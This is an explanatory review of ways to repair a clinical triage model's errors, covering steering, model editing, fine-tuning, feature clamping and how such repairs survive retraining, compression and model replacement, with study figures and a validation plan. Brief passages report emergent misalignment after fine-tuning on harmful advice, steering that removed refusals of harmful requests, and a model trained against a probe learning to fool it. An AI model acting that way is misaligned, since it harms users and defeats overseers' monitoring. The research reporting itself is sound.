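Engineers can calculate part of an edit's effect in advance. If an edit changes a layer's weight matrix from *W* to *W′*, the layer's output for a token with key *k* changes by (*W′* − *W*)*k*. They could run a few thousand ordinary messages through the original model, record the keys and find the messages for which the layer's output would change most. They would still need to test those messages on the edited model, because later layers can amplify or cancel the change.

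### Which side effects are easiest to manage?

These studies can't be used to rank the methods, because none of them applied the same tests to steering, fine-tuning and editing on the same model and error. The steering studies measured changes in behaviour, the forgetting studies measured lost accuracy, and the editing studies often counted changed predictions, so changes of the same number of points aren't comparable across them.

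Editing a single fact probably affects the fewest behaviours, if the model has few closely related facts. Steering affects more behaviours, but usually only slightly at moderate strength. The effects of fine-tuning vary most, from almost no forgetting with careful settings to malicious answers after training on bad advice.

Steering has the best-tested method for predicting which other behaviours will change and in which direction. For fine-tuning, the KL divergence can indicate a general risk of forgetting, but not which abilities it would affect. For edits, the calculation is exact only at the edited layer.

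Forgetting is the easiest side effect to detect, because ordinary tests of written answers reveal it. Emergent misalignment is also obvious if a test includes the right questions, but a purely medical test might not. Changes in tone or moral judgement from steering are harder to notice. Wrong answers about facts related to the edited one may be the hardest to find, because the edited model can still pass every general test.

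## Does the repair survive later updates?

A repaired model rarely stays unchanged. The clinic may later train it to write discharge letters, compress it to run on a cheaper computer, or replace it with a newer model. Further training changes the weights in small steps, compression rounds them, and a new model has entirely different ones, so a repair may survive one kind of update but not another. The studies below tested general behaviours, trivia facts and knowledge that researchers had removed on purpose, but none tested the repair of a clinical error.

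### Steering built into the weights

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested whether steering survives further training once engineers have built it into the weights. They used five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. To make answers briefer, they found a direction *d* by contrasting prompts that asked for short and long answers, then changed the matrices that write to the residual stream:

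*W′* = *W* + *s* *d*(*d*ᵀ*W*)

This enlarges any part of a matrix's output that already lies along *d*, by an amount that depends on the strength *s*. It can strengthen a tendency the model already has but, unlike a fixed steering vector, can't create one.

The researchers then trained all the weights of each steered model, either on ordinary questions and answers or with reinforcement learning, and measured how much of the brevity remained:

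*P* = (length before steering − length after training) ÷ (length before steering − length after steering)

Qwen3-14B's answers averaged 30.8 tokens before steering, 17.1 after steering and 26.8 after supervised training. The share of the effect that survived was therefore (30.8 − 26.8) ÷ (30.8 − 17.1) = 0.29, or 29%. A value above 1 means answers became even shorter during training.

| Model | Before steering | After steering | After supervised training (*P*) | After reinforcement learning (*P*) |
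|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 (1.00) | 54.6 (0.95) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 (1.18) | 77.4 (1.09) |
| Llama 3 8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 (1.22) | 75.1 (1.02) |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 (0.29) | 15.3 (1.13) |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 (−0.03) | 74.5 (0.96) |

Glass and colleagues consider Qwen3-14B a poor test case because its answers were short to begin with. That doesn't explain why SOLAR lost the whole effect.

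The formula overstates durability if the training itself shortens answers. Reinforcement learning shortened the answers of unsteered models from 107.8 to 95.9 tokens on average. Steered answers were 47.1 tokens shorter than unsteered ones before this training and 36.5 tokens shorter after it, so about 77% of the difference remained. The paper doesn't report this comparison for supervised training, and the Llama models' answers may have stayed short partly because of the training data.

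Glass and colleagues found that steering that stopped models from refusing harmful requests survived reinforcement learning. Supervised training undid most of the steering's effect, even though only about 0.1% of the examples contained a refusal. They did not vary that share, so nobody knows how many opposing examples it takes to undo the steering. A clinic might have the same problem if a later training set included even a few replies that played down an emergency.

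The training hardly reversed the weight change itself. If steering changed the weights by *E* and training then changed them by *U*, the share of the steering that training has undone is:

share undone = −(*U* · *E*) ÷ (*E* · *E*)

Suppose steering changed two weights by (3, 4). If later training changes them by (−3, −4), it undoes 100% of the steering change. A change of (4, −3) is just as large but undoes none of it, because it is perpendicular to the steering change. In the 20 runs, training undid at most 0.79% of the weight change from steering, even when the original behaviour had fully returned.

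Glass and colleagues infer that the trained models produce the old behaviour by another route, but did not trace that route. The repair therefore stays in the weights even if it stops working, so engineers have to test the model's answers to check it. The researchers also suspect that steering along the same direction again would not help, because the behaviour may no longer depend on that direction.

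### Edited facts after further training

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits, set of facts and type of fine-tuning. Most edits became less reliable, even though the fine-tuning data was unrelated to the edited facts. The largest reported loss was 25.3% of successful edits, after GPT-J received 10,000 AlphaEdit edits and then LoRA fine-tuning. However, the overall success rate in that run fell from 89.8% to 50.0%, which is more than losing a quarter of the successful edits could explain. The two measures must therefore count success differently, or one of them is wrong.

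After LoRA fine-tuning, the success rate of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2 fell from 93.23% to 50.45%. Full fine-tuning reduced it more, to 24.36%, although the paper calls the LoRA fall the largest. Full fine-tuning may have damaged Llama 2 more generally. On CounterFact, where an edit counts as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one, the model scored 47% to 49% in five of six runs, close to the 50% expected by chance.

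AlphaEdit's edits were usually more fragile than MEMIT's. After 100 edits to Llama 2, LoRA fine-tuning lowered AlphaEdit's success rate by 35.4 percentage points and MEMIT's by 9.7. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because AlphaEdit confines its edits to directions that existing knowledge hardly uses. Changes along those directions wouldn't affect the training loss, so training could overwrite the edits.

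This explanation is doubtful. A plain training step changes a matrix only along the keys of the training texts, so it should not change unused directions. LoRA can change the matrix along those directions, because one of its two matrices starts with random numbers. But *FisherEdit* showed experimentally that AlphaEdit's projection hardly matters.

An edit can also fail while its matrix stays the same, because the edit depends on the subject's key and training the earlier layers can change that key. In the two-number ROME example, if training changed the edited key from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6), the subject would receive only 80% of the correction.

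When an edit fails, the model doesn't necessarily return to its old answer. One edited model had learned to answer "Philadelphia" instead of "Paris", but after further training it answered "London". A clinic that checked only for the original error could miss that the correction had been lost.

### Does freezing the edited layers help?

Cheng and colleagues report that freezing the edited layers during later training, a possible way to protect edits, lowered the success rate of 100 AlphaEdit edits on Llama 2. The rate was 98% after training all layers, 72% after training only the unedited layers and 66% after training only the edited ones. They suggest that training changes each layer more when it is limited to fewer layers.

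The 98% is probably a mistake, because it and the figure for 1,000 edits are both identical to the paper's results for GPT2-XL with DoRA, a variant of LoRA. Elsewhere in the paper, Llama 2 with the same 100 edits scored 66% after LoRA and 61% after DoRA. Freezing the edited layers helped slightly compared with those scores.

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found that edited facts in GPT-2 XL lasted as well as facts from its original training when they trained only the layers after the 40th of 48. But the model then needs more training to learn the new task.

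When later training updated every layer, edited facts usually faded faster than original ones. Wen and Zhang changed 50 facts and tracked 100 others that the model already answered correctly. They then trained the model on one of four tasks, after removing any texts that mentioned these facts. Editing reduced the share of original facts the model got right from 100% to about 80%, and that share stayed about the same after later training. Accuracy on the edited facts generally fell more, including on those inserted by fine-tuning a single layer. Results on Llama 3 8B were similar.

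Edits could fade even when the model initially assigned them a high probability. After one edit, GPT-2 XL named Apple as the developer of Windows Mobile with a probability of 99.2%. After 1.2 passes through the new training data, that probability was 4.9%, and the model's most likely answer was Intel. Wen and Zhang suggest that original facts last because the model learned them from many different wordings, whereas an edit typically uses only one. If so, a repair that uses several wordings should last longer, but they did not test this.

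Most of the models in these two studies are old (GPT2-XL dates from 2019, GPT-J from 2021 and Llama 2 from 2023), so the exact rates of loss may not apply to current models.

### Fine-tuned repairs after further training

Fine-tuned repairs can also be lost if the clinic later trains its model on something else, such as discharge letters. A fine-tuned behaviour can disappear quickly, as emergent misalignment did in GPT-4o.

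The clinic can reduce this risk by mixing the repair examples into every later training set. It is unclear whether fine-tuning lasts longer than embedded steering, because Glass and colleagues did not compare their steered models with models trained to be brief.

### Features and steering vectors after further training

Later training can't erase a run-time repair, which is stored outside the weights, but it can change the activations the repair acts on. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained four versions of Gemma 3 1B on different tasks and read their activations with autoencoders made for the original model. After training on a reasoning task, the activations at layer 22 still had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original ones, but the similarity of the feature values was only 0.557. At layer 7, the figures were 0.996 and 0.874.

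Activations can point in nearly the same direction and still differ in an important feature. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but a feature that reads only the second number, with negative values set to zero, is 1 for the first activation and 0 for the second. If a clinic's repair clamped that feature to zero and an update changed the activation from the first to the second, the clamp would no longer do anything, even if the model still made the error for another reason.

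Chopra's result doesn't show that the autoencoder no longer fit the model, because training is supposed to change which features are active. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports a more direct test on Dream-7B, a model that generates text by filling in masked words. An autoencoder trained on the base model worked almost as well in the instruction-tuned version as one trained on that version, except at the deepest layer. Wang and colleagues likewise used an autoencoder trained on a base model to study their misaligned versions of GPT-4o.

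Engineers may therefore be able to keep an autoencoder for an early or middle layer, but they should check that clamping the chosen features still corrects errors. They might also limit drift during training. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026), penalizing changes in activations kept an existing autoencoder accurate for CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

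Steering vectors can carry over between closely related models. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), vectors trained to improve one model's mathematics usually gave some benefit in another of the same family and size, such as the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B. A clinic that has kept its contrasting examples can also recompute a difference-of-means vector from the updated model. For this reason, Glass and colleagues prefer run-time steering to embedded steering where the software allows it.

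### Compression

Quantisation saves memory by storing numbers with fewer bits, often 8 or 4 instead of 16. If the allowed values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.52 is stored as 0.5. A repair that raises this weight to 0.54 is lost, because 0.54 also rounds to 0.5. A repair that raises it to 0.56 becomes larger than intended, because 0.56 rounds to 0.6. In a large matrix, some weights will cross a rounding boundary and others won't, so rounding can distort a repair without removing it completely.

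Most of the direct evidence comes from unlearning, which changes weights to remove knowledge. Earlier research cited in *KUDA* (2026) found that quantisation can cancel these changes and bring the knowledge back. *KUDA*'s method held up at 8 and 4 bits, although 4-bit quantisation made the model somewhat less capable in general. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) also reports only a small loss from quantising a model after the intervention. Quantising first worked slightly better, which suggests that a clinic should repair the quantised model if its method allows.

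Quantisation can also remove knowledge that nobody meant to change. In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026), researchers rounded activations to 4 bits and asked each model 2,000 trivia questions. Even with the best setting, each model lost 139 to 164 correct answers and gained only 44 to 58. Facts that fewer models knew disappeared first. *Through a Compressed Lens* (2025) reports larger losses in smaller models. Edited facts could also disappear early if they are as fragile under quantisation as under further training, but neither study tested edited facts.

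Pruning, another form of compression, sets many weights to zero. Its effect on autoencoders depends on how engineers choose those weights. According to *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), a public autoencoder left 1.1% of the variance in Gemma 3 1B's activations unexplained. After the researchers removed half the model's weights, this rose to 2.4% with a pruning method called Wanda and 7.7% when they removed the smallest weights. Removing the smallest weights also cut the average number of active features from 11.4 to 4.5, so the feature a clamp targets might no longer activate.

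### Carrying directions to a new model

Independently trained models can represent the same concept along different directions. Suppose urgency lies along (1, 0) in the clinic's old model and along (−0.6, 0.8) in the new one. Adding the old vector to the new model's activations would reduce urgency, because the dot product of the two directions is −0.6. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports such reversals in very small models and corrects them by rotating the vector to match the new model's activations.

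Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a similar approach on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. They ran 12,800 neutral texts through both models in each pair and fitted a formula that predicts the new model's activation from the old one's:

*h*(new) ≈ *M* *h*(old) + *b*

A steering vector *v* then becomes *Mv*. The offset *b* drops out because a steering vector is a difference between two activations.

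For truthfulness and positive sentiment, the converted vectors had 44% to 93% of the effect of vectors computed in the new model. Converted probes did better, keeping 81% to 91% of their performance above chance. For steering towards "I don't know", the converted vectors had only 30% to 79% of the effect. A clinic would therefore do better to compute a new vector if it still has its labelled messages, and would need conversion mainly if it had lost them. A probe that monitors the model for possible emergencies would be easier to carry over.

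### Carrying weight changes to a new model

An edit to one model's matrix depends on that model's keys and values, so engineers would normally have to calculate it again for a new model. The total weight change from fine-tuning sometimes carries over. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, subtracted a model's weights before fine-tuning from its weights afterwards and added the difference to a newer version:

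*W*(new, repaired) = *W*(new) + [*W*(old, repaired) − *W*(old)]

Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.0 8B on Turkish and added the resulting weight changes to Llama 3.1 8B. The newer model's score on a Turkish knowledge test rose from 27.7% to 43.2% without further training. The same method lowered the Sinhala score from 33.0% to 32.3%, because Llama 3.1 was already better at Sinhala than the fine-tuned older model. A clinic should likewise check whether a new model still makes the old error before carrying over the repair.

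The transfer works only if the two versions are similar enough. Lin and colleagues took several checkpoints from different points in OLMo 2 7B's original training and fine-tuned each on mathematics. They then added each resulting change in weights to the final checkpoint. That checkpoint scored 65.5% on school mathematics by itself and 75.5% after direct fine-tuning.

| Source of the weight difference | Score after adding it | Score after adding it and fine-tuning again |
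|---|---|---|
| Early in the main training stage | 19.6% | 78.6% |
| Middle of the main stage | 17.3% | 78.7% |
| End of the main stage | 70.3% | 78.8% |
| Middle of the second stage | 77.1% | 77.2% |

Differences from distant checkpoints badly damaged the model, but after it was fine-tuned again, all four combinations beat direct fine-tuning. An old repair can therefore be a useful starting point even when it does harm by itself. The transferred skills were broad and learned from 220,000 examples, so a small repair might not transfer in the same way.

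LoRA matrices have the same limitation. *ReLoRA* (2026) reports that matrices trained for Llama 3.1 8B worked less well on every updated version than on the original. If the new model has a different design, the matrices may not fit at all. *Heirloom* (2026), which concerns personalised models on phones, describes a new model with fewer layers, most of which lack the parts that the old matrices modified. The paper proposes training the new model on the old personalised model's outputs. A clinic that had lost its labels could do the same, but the new model would also learn the old one's remaining mistakes.

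### What has to be redone

| Repair | After further training | After compression | With a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature clamping | Check the autoencoder's fit and the clamp's effect; search for features again if needed | Make the same checks | Find or train a new autoencoder and search again |
| Run-time steering | Recompute the vector and adjust its strength | Recompute and adjust | Recompute and adjust |
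| Embedded steering | Test the behaviour; find a new direction if it has returned | Test the behaviour; embed it again if needed | Find a new direction and embed it |
| Model editing | Test every edited fact and repeat failed edits | Test and repeat failed edits | Test every fact and edit those still wrong |
| Fine-tuning | Include the repair examples in the new training, then test | Test and retrain if needed | Retrain on the kept examples, possibly from the old weight difference |

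Recomputing a steering vector is usually the least work, because it needs only one pass through the examples and some tuning. Clamping can take the most work if the new model has no public autoencoder. Repeating the edits is quick for a short list of facts, but the engineers need a record of every correction, including those that still seem to work.

The clinic can avoid some of this work by making other changes first. If it plans to train the model on discharge letters and then compress it, it could edit facts after both steps. A clinic that uses a closed model can only keep its labelled messages and use them to fine-tune the replacement model, if the provider still offers fine-tuning.

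## Can features guide the training instead of replacing it?

Fine-tuning doesn't always teach a model the intended lesson. If most of the emergencies in the clinic's repair set mention bleeding, the model may learn to flag bleeding and keep missing other emergencies. If engineers can find a feature for bleeding, they can use it during training to influence what the weights learn. Most of the methods below don't need the feature after training.

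### Hiding a concept during training

Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025 to keep models from learning unintended habits, such as gender bias. Engineers choose directions that represent the unwanted concept and remove them from the residual stream at every training step. After training, the model runs normally, without this removal.

Suppose a later layer computes urgency like this:

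urgency = *a* × severity + *b* × bleeding

A training step changes *b* in proportion to the value of the bleeding feature. If the software holds that value at zero, *b* stays the same, and training can reduce the error only by changing *a*. But if *b* was already too large, its old effect returns once the software stops holding the value at zero. The method can therefore keep a repair from teaching the model a new shortcut, but it doesn't directly remove an old one.

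Results from other researchers are mixed. In *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025), a model had learned an unwanted behaviour from texts warning against it. Clamping four features to zero at run time left the rate of this behaviour at 88%, while fine-tuning with the features clamped reduced it to 0%. Further training can erase a behaviour by itself, though, so the drop can be attributed to the clamp only if the same training without it fails. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes removing five directions throughout training to prevent such traces, but this weakened them only modestly.

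Hiding a concept also hides its legitimate uses. Bleeding, for example, is often a real sign of danger. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes finding the direction from the LoRA weight changes, without labels, and blocking only the misleading correlation. The model can still use what it already knew about the concept.

### Supplying a trait so that the weights needn't learn it

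Preventative steering, which Anthropic researchers proposed in 2025, keeps a model from acquiring a bad trait by adding that trait's steering vector during training. Suppose the training examples would raise the trait's score from 0 to 2. If the vector already raises it by 2, the weights don't need to change to produce the trait, and the score returns to 0 when engineers remove the vector. If the vector raises it by 5, the weights learn to lower it by 3, and the finished model scores −3 without the vector.

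Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared this with adding well-chosen data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on subtly harmful answers, which can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions (emergent misalignment). The alternative to steering was to add 5% more examples from an ordinary instruction set. They chose examples whose answers misaligned models found much less likely than an aligned model did. These are the results for medical training data:

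| Training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Harmful medical answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Harmful medical answers | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| The same, with preventative steering | 0.2% | 29.7% |
| The same, with 5% selected data | 1.5% | 52.4% |
| Correct medical answers | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Across four fields, steering reduced emergent misalignment by 96.6% and the selected data reduced it by 94.3%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the two methods are close to tied. Kaczér and colleagues see an advantage in the selected data letting the model keep its narrow bad behaviour, because a company that offers fine-tuning wants its customers' training to work. A clinic that had unknowingly trained on bad advice would want that behaviour gone, and steering left more than half of it. Correct labels did better than either method.

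Preventative steering also failed with reinforcement learning. Ordinary training raised a smaller model's accuracy on school mathematics from 66.3% to 90.7%, but training with the vector added at the same strength as before lowered it to 38.3%. One likely reason is that in reinforcement learning the model writes its own training answers, so the vector distorts those too.

A gentler option is to penalise the model only when training strengthens a harmful feature. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, selected SAE features that caused misbehaviour when added to a normal Llama 3.1 8B and reduced it when subtracted from a misaligned version. For most of these features, the penalty is:

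penalty = λ × (value during training − value in the original model)²

The penalty applies only if the feature has become stronger. If its value rises from 1.0 to 1.5, the penalty is 0.25λ, and if it falls to 0.5, there is none. For features that fall as the model becomes misaligned, the penalty applies to decreases instead.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose the features using bad financial advice, but the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93% across six fields. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. The misalignment returned with prolonged training, apparently through other features or layers.

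### Removing documentation artefacts from a clinical model

Discharge notes contain separators, template headings and placeholders for deleted names. These can correlate with patients' outcomes at one hospital without reflecting how ill anyone is. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) tried to stop models from relying on this text, using a method called CAST. The models predicted from an intensive-care discharge note whether the patient would die within 30 days. The dataset had 49,832 notes from one hospital, and the patient died within that time in about 1,830 cases. Both models, ClinicalBERT and Clinical-Longformer, are small and classify text rather than generate it.

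They first trained autoencoders on 200,000 notes. A language model then read the ten passages that activated each feature most strongly and labelled the feature three times. If the model labelled it a formatting or de-identification artefact unrelated to mortality all three times, CAST subtracted the feature's contribution at one layer while training the layers above. The subtraction continues after training, so the autoencoder has to run with the deployed model.

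Mu and Chen compared CAST with ordinary fine-tuning and with deleting visible artefacts from the notes. The table gives results for one of their autoencoder types. Missed deaths and false alarms both lower F1, so a higher score is better.

| Model and layer | Method | F1, standard threshold | F1, tuned threshold | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, 11 | Fine-tuning | 0.260 | 0.294 | 0.832 |
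| | Deleting artefacts | 0.247 | 0.300 | 0.855 |
| | CAST | 0.296 | 0.300 | 0.858 |
| ClinicalBERT, 8 | Fine-tuning | 0.255 | 0.261 | 0.825 |
| | Deleting artefacts | 0.224 | 0.290 | 0.823 |
| | CAST | 0.284 | 0.270 | 0.843 |
| Longformer, 11 | Fine-tuning | 0.176 | 0.329 | 0.867 |
| | Deleting artefacts | 0.225 | 0.324 | 0.857 |
| | CAST | 0.279 | 0.341 | 0.874 |
| Longformer, 8 | Fine-tuning | 0.203 | 0.279 | 0.856 |
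| | Deleting artefacts | 0.304 | 0.284 | 0.837 |
| | CAST | 0.304 | 0.309 | 0.852 |

Much of CAST's large advantage over fine-tuning at the standard threshold came from correcting a badly placed threshold, which engineers can do without an autoencoder. Choosing the threshold on separate patients raised the fine-tuned Longformer's F1 from 0.176 to 0.329 at layer 11, well above CAST's 0.279 at the standard threshold. Across the eight comparisons for two autoencoder types, none of CAST's F1 gains at a tuned threshold was statistically significant, though its AUROC was significantly higher in four.

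The fine-tuning baseline was also weak, because it trained only the layers above the one where CAST acted. Moving CAST to layer 4 left more layers to train, and fine-tuned ClinicalBERT then reached an F1 of 0.294 at the standard threshold, close to CAST's 0.296 at layer 11. CAST itself improved to 0.306 at layer 4. Every result comes from one random seed, so differences this small could be due to chance in training.

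The main hope for CAST is that a model without these shortcuts will work better at other hospitals, but this remains untested. Mu and Chen ran the models on 42,548 notes from an older collection, MIMIC-III, but these came from the same hospital, and the autoencoders had been trained on notes from that collection. The researchers acknowledge that this is not a test of distribution shift.

The feature labels also need checking. The main results label one feature "COPD exacerbation", a worsening of chronic lung disease, but the appendix describes it as worsening symptoms in general and gives an example passage about fever, pain and drainage. In the appendix's longer list, the feature that pushed predictions most strongly towards death was active on mentions of a soft abdomen, which is a normal finding. A clinician could investigate this oddity because CAST lists the influential features, which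 plain fine-tuning does not do.

### Turning a steering vector into weight changes

If the clinic already has a steering vector that works, *Steer2Edit* offers a way to make it permanent without training. Engineers first compute a difference-of-means vector *v*, scaled to length 1, for the output of each attention and MLP block. For every attention head and MLP neuron, they then calculate *g*, the cosine similarity between *v* and the component's average output. This determines how much to change the component:

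λ = sign(*g*) × max(|*g*| − *t*, 0) ÷ *c*

The threshold *t* leaves weakly related components alone, and *c* sets the overall strength. With *t* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.2, a component with *g* = 0.5 gets λ = 1, one with *g* = 0.2 gets 0, and one with *g* = −0.4 gets −0.5. The new weights are:

*W′* = *W* + λ*v*(*v*ᵀ*W*) ÷ ‖*v*ᵀ*W*‖

This strengthens components that already push along *v* and weakens those that push against it. Glass and colleagues' embedded steering uses one strength throughout but has the same form, so further supervised training might undo these edits too.

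The edits raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals of prompts designed to get around its safety training from 49.9% to 88.2%. Its average score on three ability tests fell from 35.5% to 28.0%. Ordinary steering at its highest strength raised refusals to 80.1%, but the model then also refused 76.0% of harmless prompts that looked risky. It refused 66.4% of those harmless prompts after the edits and 60.1% originally. The drop in ability varied between models. On the 70-billion-parameter version, refusals rose from 66.6% to 97.0%, but the school mathematics score fell from 48.3% to 26.9%. A vision-language model had a similar rise in refusals with almost no loss of ability.

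*Steer2Edit* also includes one of the few direct comparisons with fine-tuning on the same data. Full fine-tuning moved the models towards the desired behaviour but weakened their other abilities about as much as ordinary steering did. Rank-1 LoRA hardly changed the models. The edits gave a better balance between the desired behaviour and other abilities in all three settings: refusals, truthfulness and shorter reasoning.

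The comparison put fine-tuning at a disadvantage because it used only the good examples, while the steering vectors were built from both good and bad ones. In the safety test, the model was therefore fine-tuned only on refusals, and the helpful answers to harmless questions were used only to build the vector. A model trained only on refusals will predictably refuse too much, and adding those helpful answers to the training data would be standard practice. The weak LoRA result may also reflect the training settings, since other researchers have caused emergent misalignment with rank-1 LoRA.

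AlphaEdit did even worse, raising refusals by only 0.4 percentage points. It changed a single layer and was designed to edit facts, so this is further evidence that fact editing is a poor way to change a model's general behavior.

The edits improved truthfulness even with imperfect labels. The truthfulness vectors depended on a language model's labels for 408 answers, and a second model disagreed with 66 of those labels. The edits raised Llama 3 8B's truthfulness score from 40.3% to 53.1% with the first model's labels and to 50.6% with the second's. The edits based on the second set preserved more of Llama's other abilities.

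### Using features as rewards

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes as graders in reinforcement learning to make Gemma 3 12B state fewer false facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro first used web search to check claims in Gemma's answers, and the researchers trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict Gemini's verdicts. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it, and other probes scored the retractions and corrections. Grading the first 300 training steps with probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 with Gemini.

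The trained model alone accounts for only 10 points of the headline 58% reduction in false claims. The other 48 come from running the probes at deployment and having the model revise the claims they flag. Most of those points also depend on inserting the revisions into the answer as the model writes it. The original Gemma, with the same monitoring and its own revisions inserted, already reduced false claims by roughly 30%.

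Training against a probe can teach a model to fool it. Prasad and colleagues guarded against this by running the scoring probes on a frozen copy of the original model, whose activations training couldn't change. The trained model made as many claims as before, so it hadn't simply become vaguer. The main comparisons are with the untrained model and with Gemma grading itself, so they don't show whether supervised fine-tuning on Gemini's corrections would have worked as well.

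A clinic could likewise use an urgency probe to grade the model's decisions on thousands of unlabelled messages. But if the probe had learned little more than vocabulary, as the one in Basu and colleagues' study may have, the model would also learn to flag messages by their vocabulary.

### Could better data do the same job?

| Method | What the feature adds to data selection | If the feature is mislabelled | What runs at deployment |
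|---|---|---|---|
| Concept ablation | Blocks a cue that runs through all the data | Training can't use evidence the model needs | Nothing extra |
| Preventative steering | Counters a trait too diffuse to filter out | Training may weaken a useful trait | Nothing extra |
| CAST | Finds artefacts nobody thought to list | Every prediction lacks some clinical evidence | The autoencoder |
| *Steer2Edit* | Locates the components to change | The edits strengthen the wrong behaviour | Nothing extra |
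| Features as rewards | Grades answers that have no labels | The model learns whatever the probe prefers | Probes, for most of the gain |

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tested when filtering the data is enough. They planted traits such as overconfidence and a habit of mentioning goblins in the training data of Llama 3.1 8B. For broad traits, removing the tokens that expressed them worked less reliably than steering during training or subtracting a feature's score from the reward. For formatting habits such as bold text and emoji, which occupy a few identifiable tokens, filtering was among the best methods. Missing an emergency is more like overconfidence than like bold text, so filtering tokens probably wouldn't fix it.

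This evidence doesn't show that guiding training with features works better than well-tuned fine-tuning without them. Only Kaczér and colleagues tuned a data-based alternative as carefully as the feature-based method, and they found that the two reduced emergent misalignment about equally.

Features may be most useful before training starts. Bhalla and colleagues compared SAE features in the preferred and rejected answers of a public training set, and the differences predicted most of the variation in how the model's features changed after training. The comparison also revealed examples in which the preferred answer complied with an unsafe request. The clinic could run the same check on its repair set. If it found that "emergency" mostly coincides with "bleeding", it could collect more messages about fever and chest pain. If the feature's label were wrong, the staff would lose some time,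 but the model would be no worse.

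## How would a repair be validated before high-stakes use?

None of the clinical studies above justifies using a repaired model in patient care. Basu and colleagues came closest to testing the clinic's problem, but they calculated their steering vector from the same hazards they tested it on. A clinic that wanted to rely on a repair would have to run its own study and decide beforehand what counts as passing.

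### Freezing the repair

The engineers freeze the whole system before anyone looks at the test messages, including the weights, the prompt, any autoencoder, the chosen features or vector and their strength, the decoding method, and the program that parses the model's answers. If they change any of these after seeing the results, they need new test messages.

The clinic also writes down its criteria. It might require the repaired model to catch at least 10 percentage points more emergencies while adding no more than 2 false alarms per 100 harmless messages. Clinicians should choose these numbers, because the right values depend on how bad a missed emergency is compared with a false alarm.

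### Choosing the test messages

The test messages must be ones that nobody used to find features, calculate vectors, write training examples or choose settings. All of a patient's messages should go into the same part of the split, because a random split can put messages about the same problem in both the test set and the data used for the repair. The safest test uses messages that new patients send after the repair is frozen.

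Most test messages should come from the clinic's ordinary inbox. Invented cases are useful for testing rare emergencies, but the clinic should report those results separately because models can do much better on invented cases than on real messages. In Basu and colleagues' study, Qwen 2.5 7B before repair caught 62 of 132 hazards in cases written by physicians (47%) but only 3 of 12 in real messages (25%).

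Ordinary messages contain few emergencies. In that study, 12 of the 200 real messages (6%) were hazards. At that rate, the clinic would need about 144 ÷ 0.06 = 2,400 messages to find 144 hazards, the number in the whole study. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is wide, from 3.5% to 10.2%, so the clinic might need between 1,400 and 4,200 messages.

### Comparing the two models on the same messages

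Both models answer every test message. McNemar's test then uses only the cases where one model is right and the other is wrong. If *b* is the number of corrections and *c* the number of disruptions, the test statistic (with a continuity correction for small numbers) is:

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² ÷ (*b* + *c*)

The best steering result on Qwen had 19 corrections and 4 disruptions, which gives a test statistic of 14² ÷ 23 = 8.5. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If corrections and disruptions were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur about 3 times in 1,000. Basu and colleagues tried 11 settings on Qwen, and the result remains significant after adjusting for choosing the best of them.

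A repair can produce a statistically significant gain and still leave most of the missed hazards undetected. The detection rate rose from 45% to 56%, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of about 4 to 17 percentage points, but the model still missed 64 of the 144 hazards.

New messages would probably show a smaller effect. With 12 corrections and 6 disruptions, the statistic would be 25 ÷ 18 = 1.4, which is not significant. With four times as many hazards and the same rates, there would be 48 corrections and 24 disruptions, and the statistic would be 7.3. Finding that many hazards at 6% prevalence would take about 9,600 messages.

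The clinic can reduce the labelling work because a message's label affects the comparison only when one model flags the message and the other doesn't. Clinicians could label all of these disagreements and a random sample of the other messages. They need the sample to estimate how many emergencies both models miss.

Emergencies and harmless messages need separate tests. Suppose a repair removes 40 false alarms but misses 10 emergencies that the old model caught. A test on all the messages together would count 40 corrections and 10 disruptions. The resulting statistic of 16.8 would be highly significant in favour of the repaired model, even though it misses more emergencies.

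### Random controls and the best prompt

When a model is retested on cases chosen because it got them wrong, its results tend to improve even if the repair does nothing useful. Suppose a model always catches 40 of 100 emergencies, always misses another 40 and has an even chance of catching each of the other 20. On the first run, it catches about 50. If engineers rerun the unchanged model on the 50 it missed, it will catch about 5 of them, because about 10 of the 50 are cases it catches half the time. This looks like a correction rate of 10%. The model would also miss about 5 of the 50 it caught the first time, but a test limited to the missed cases wouldn't show that.

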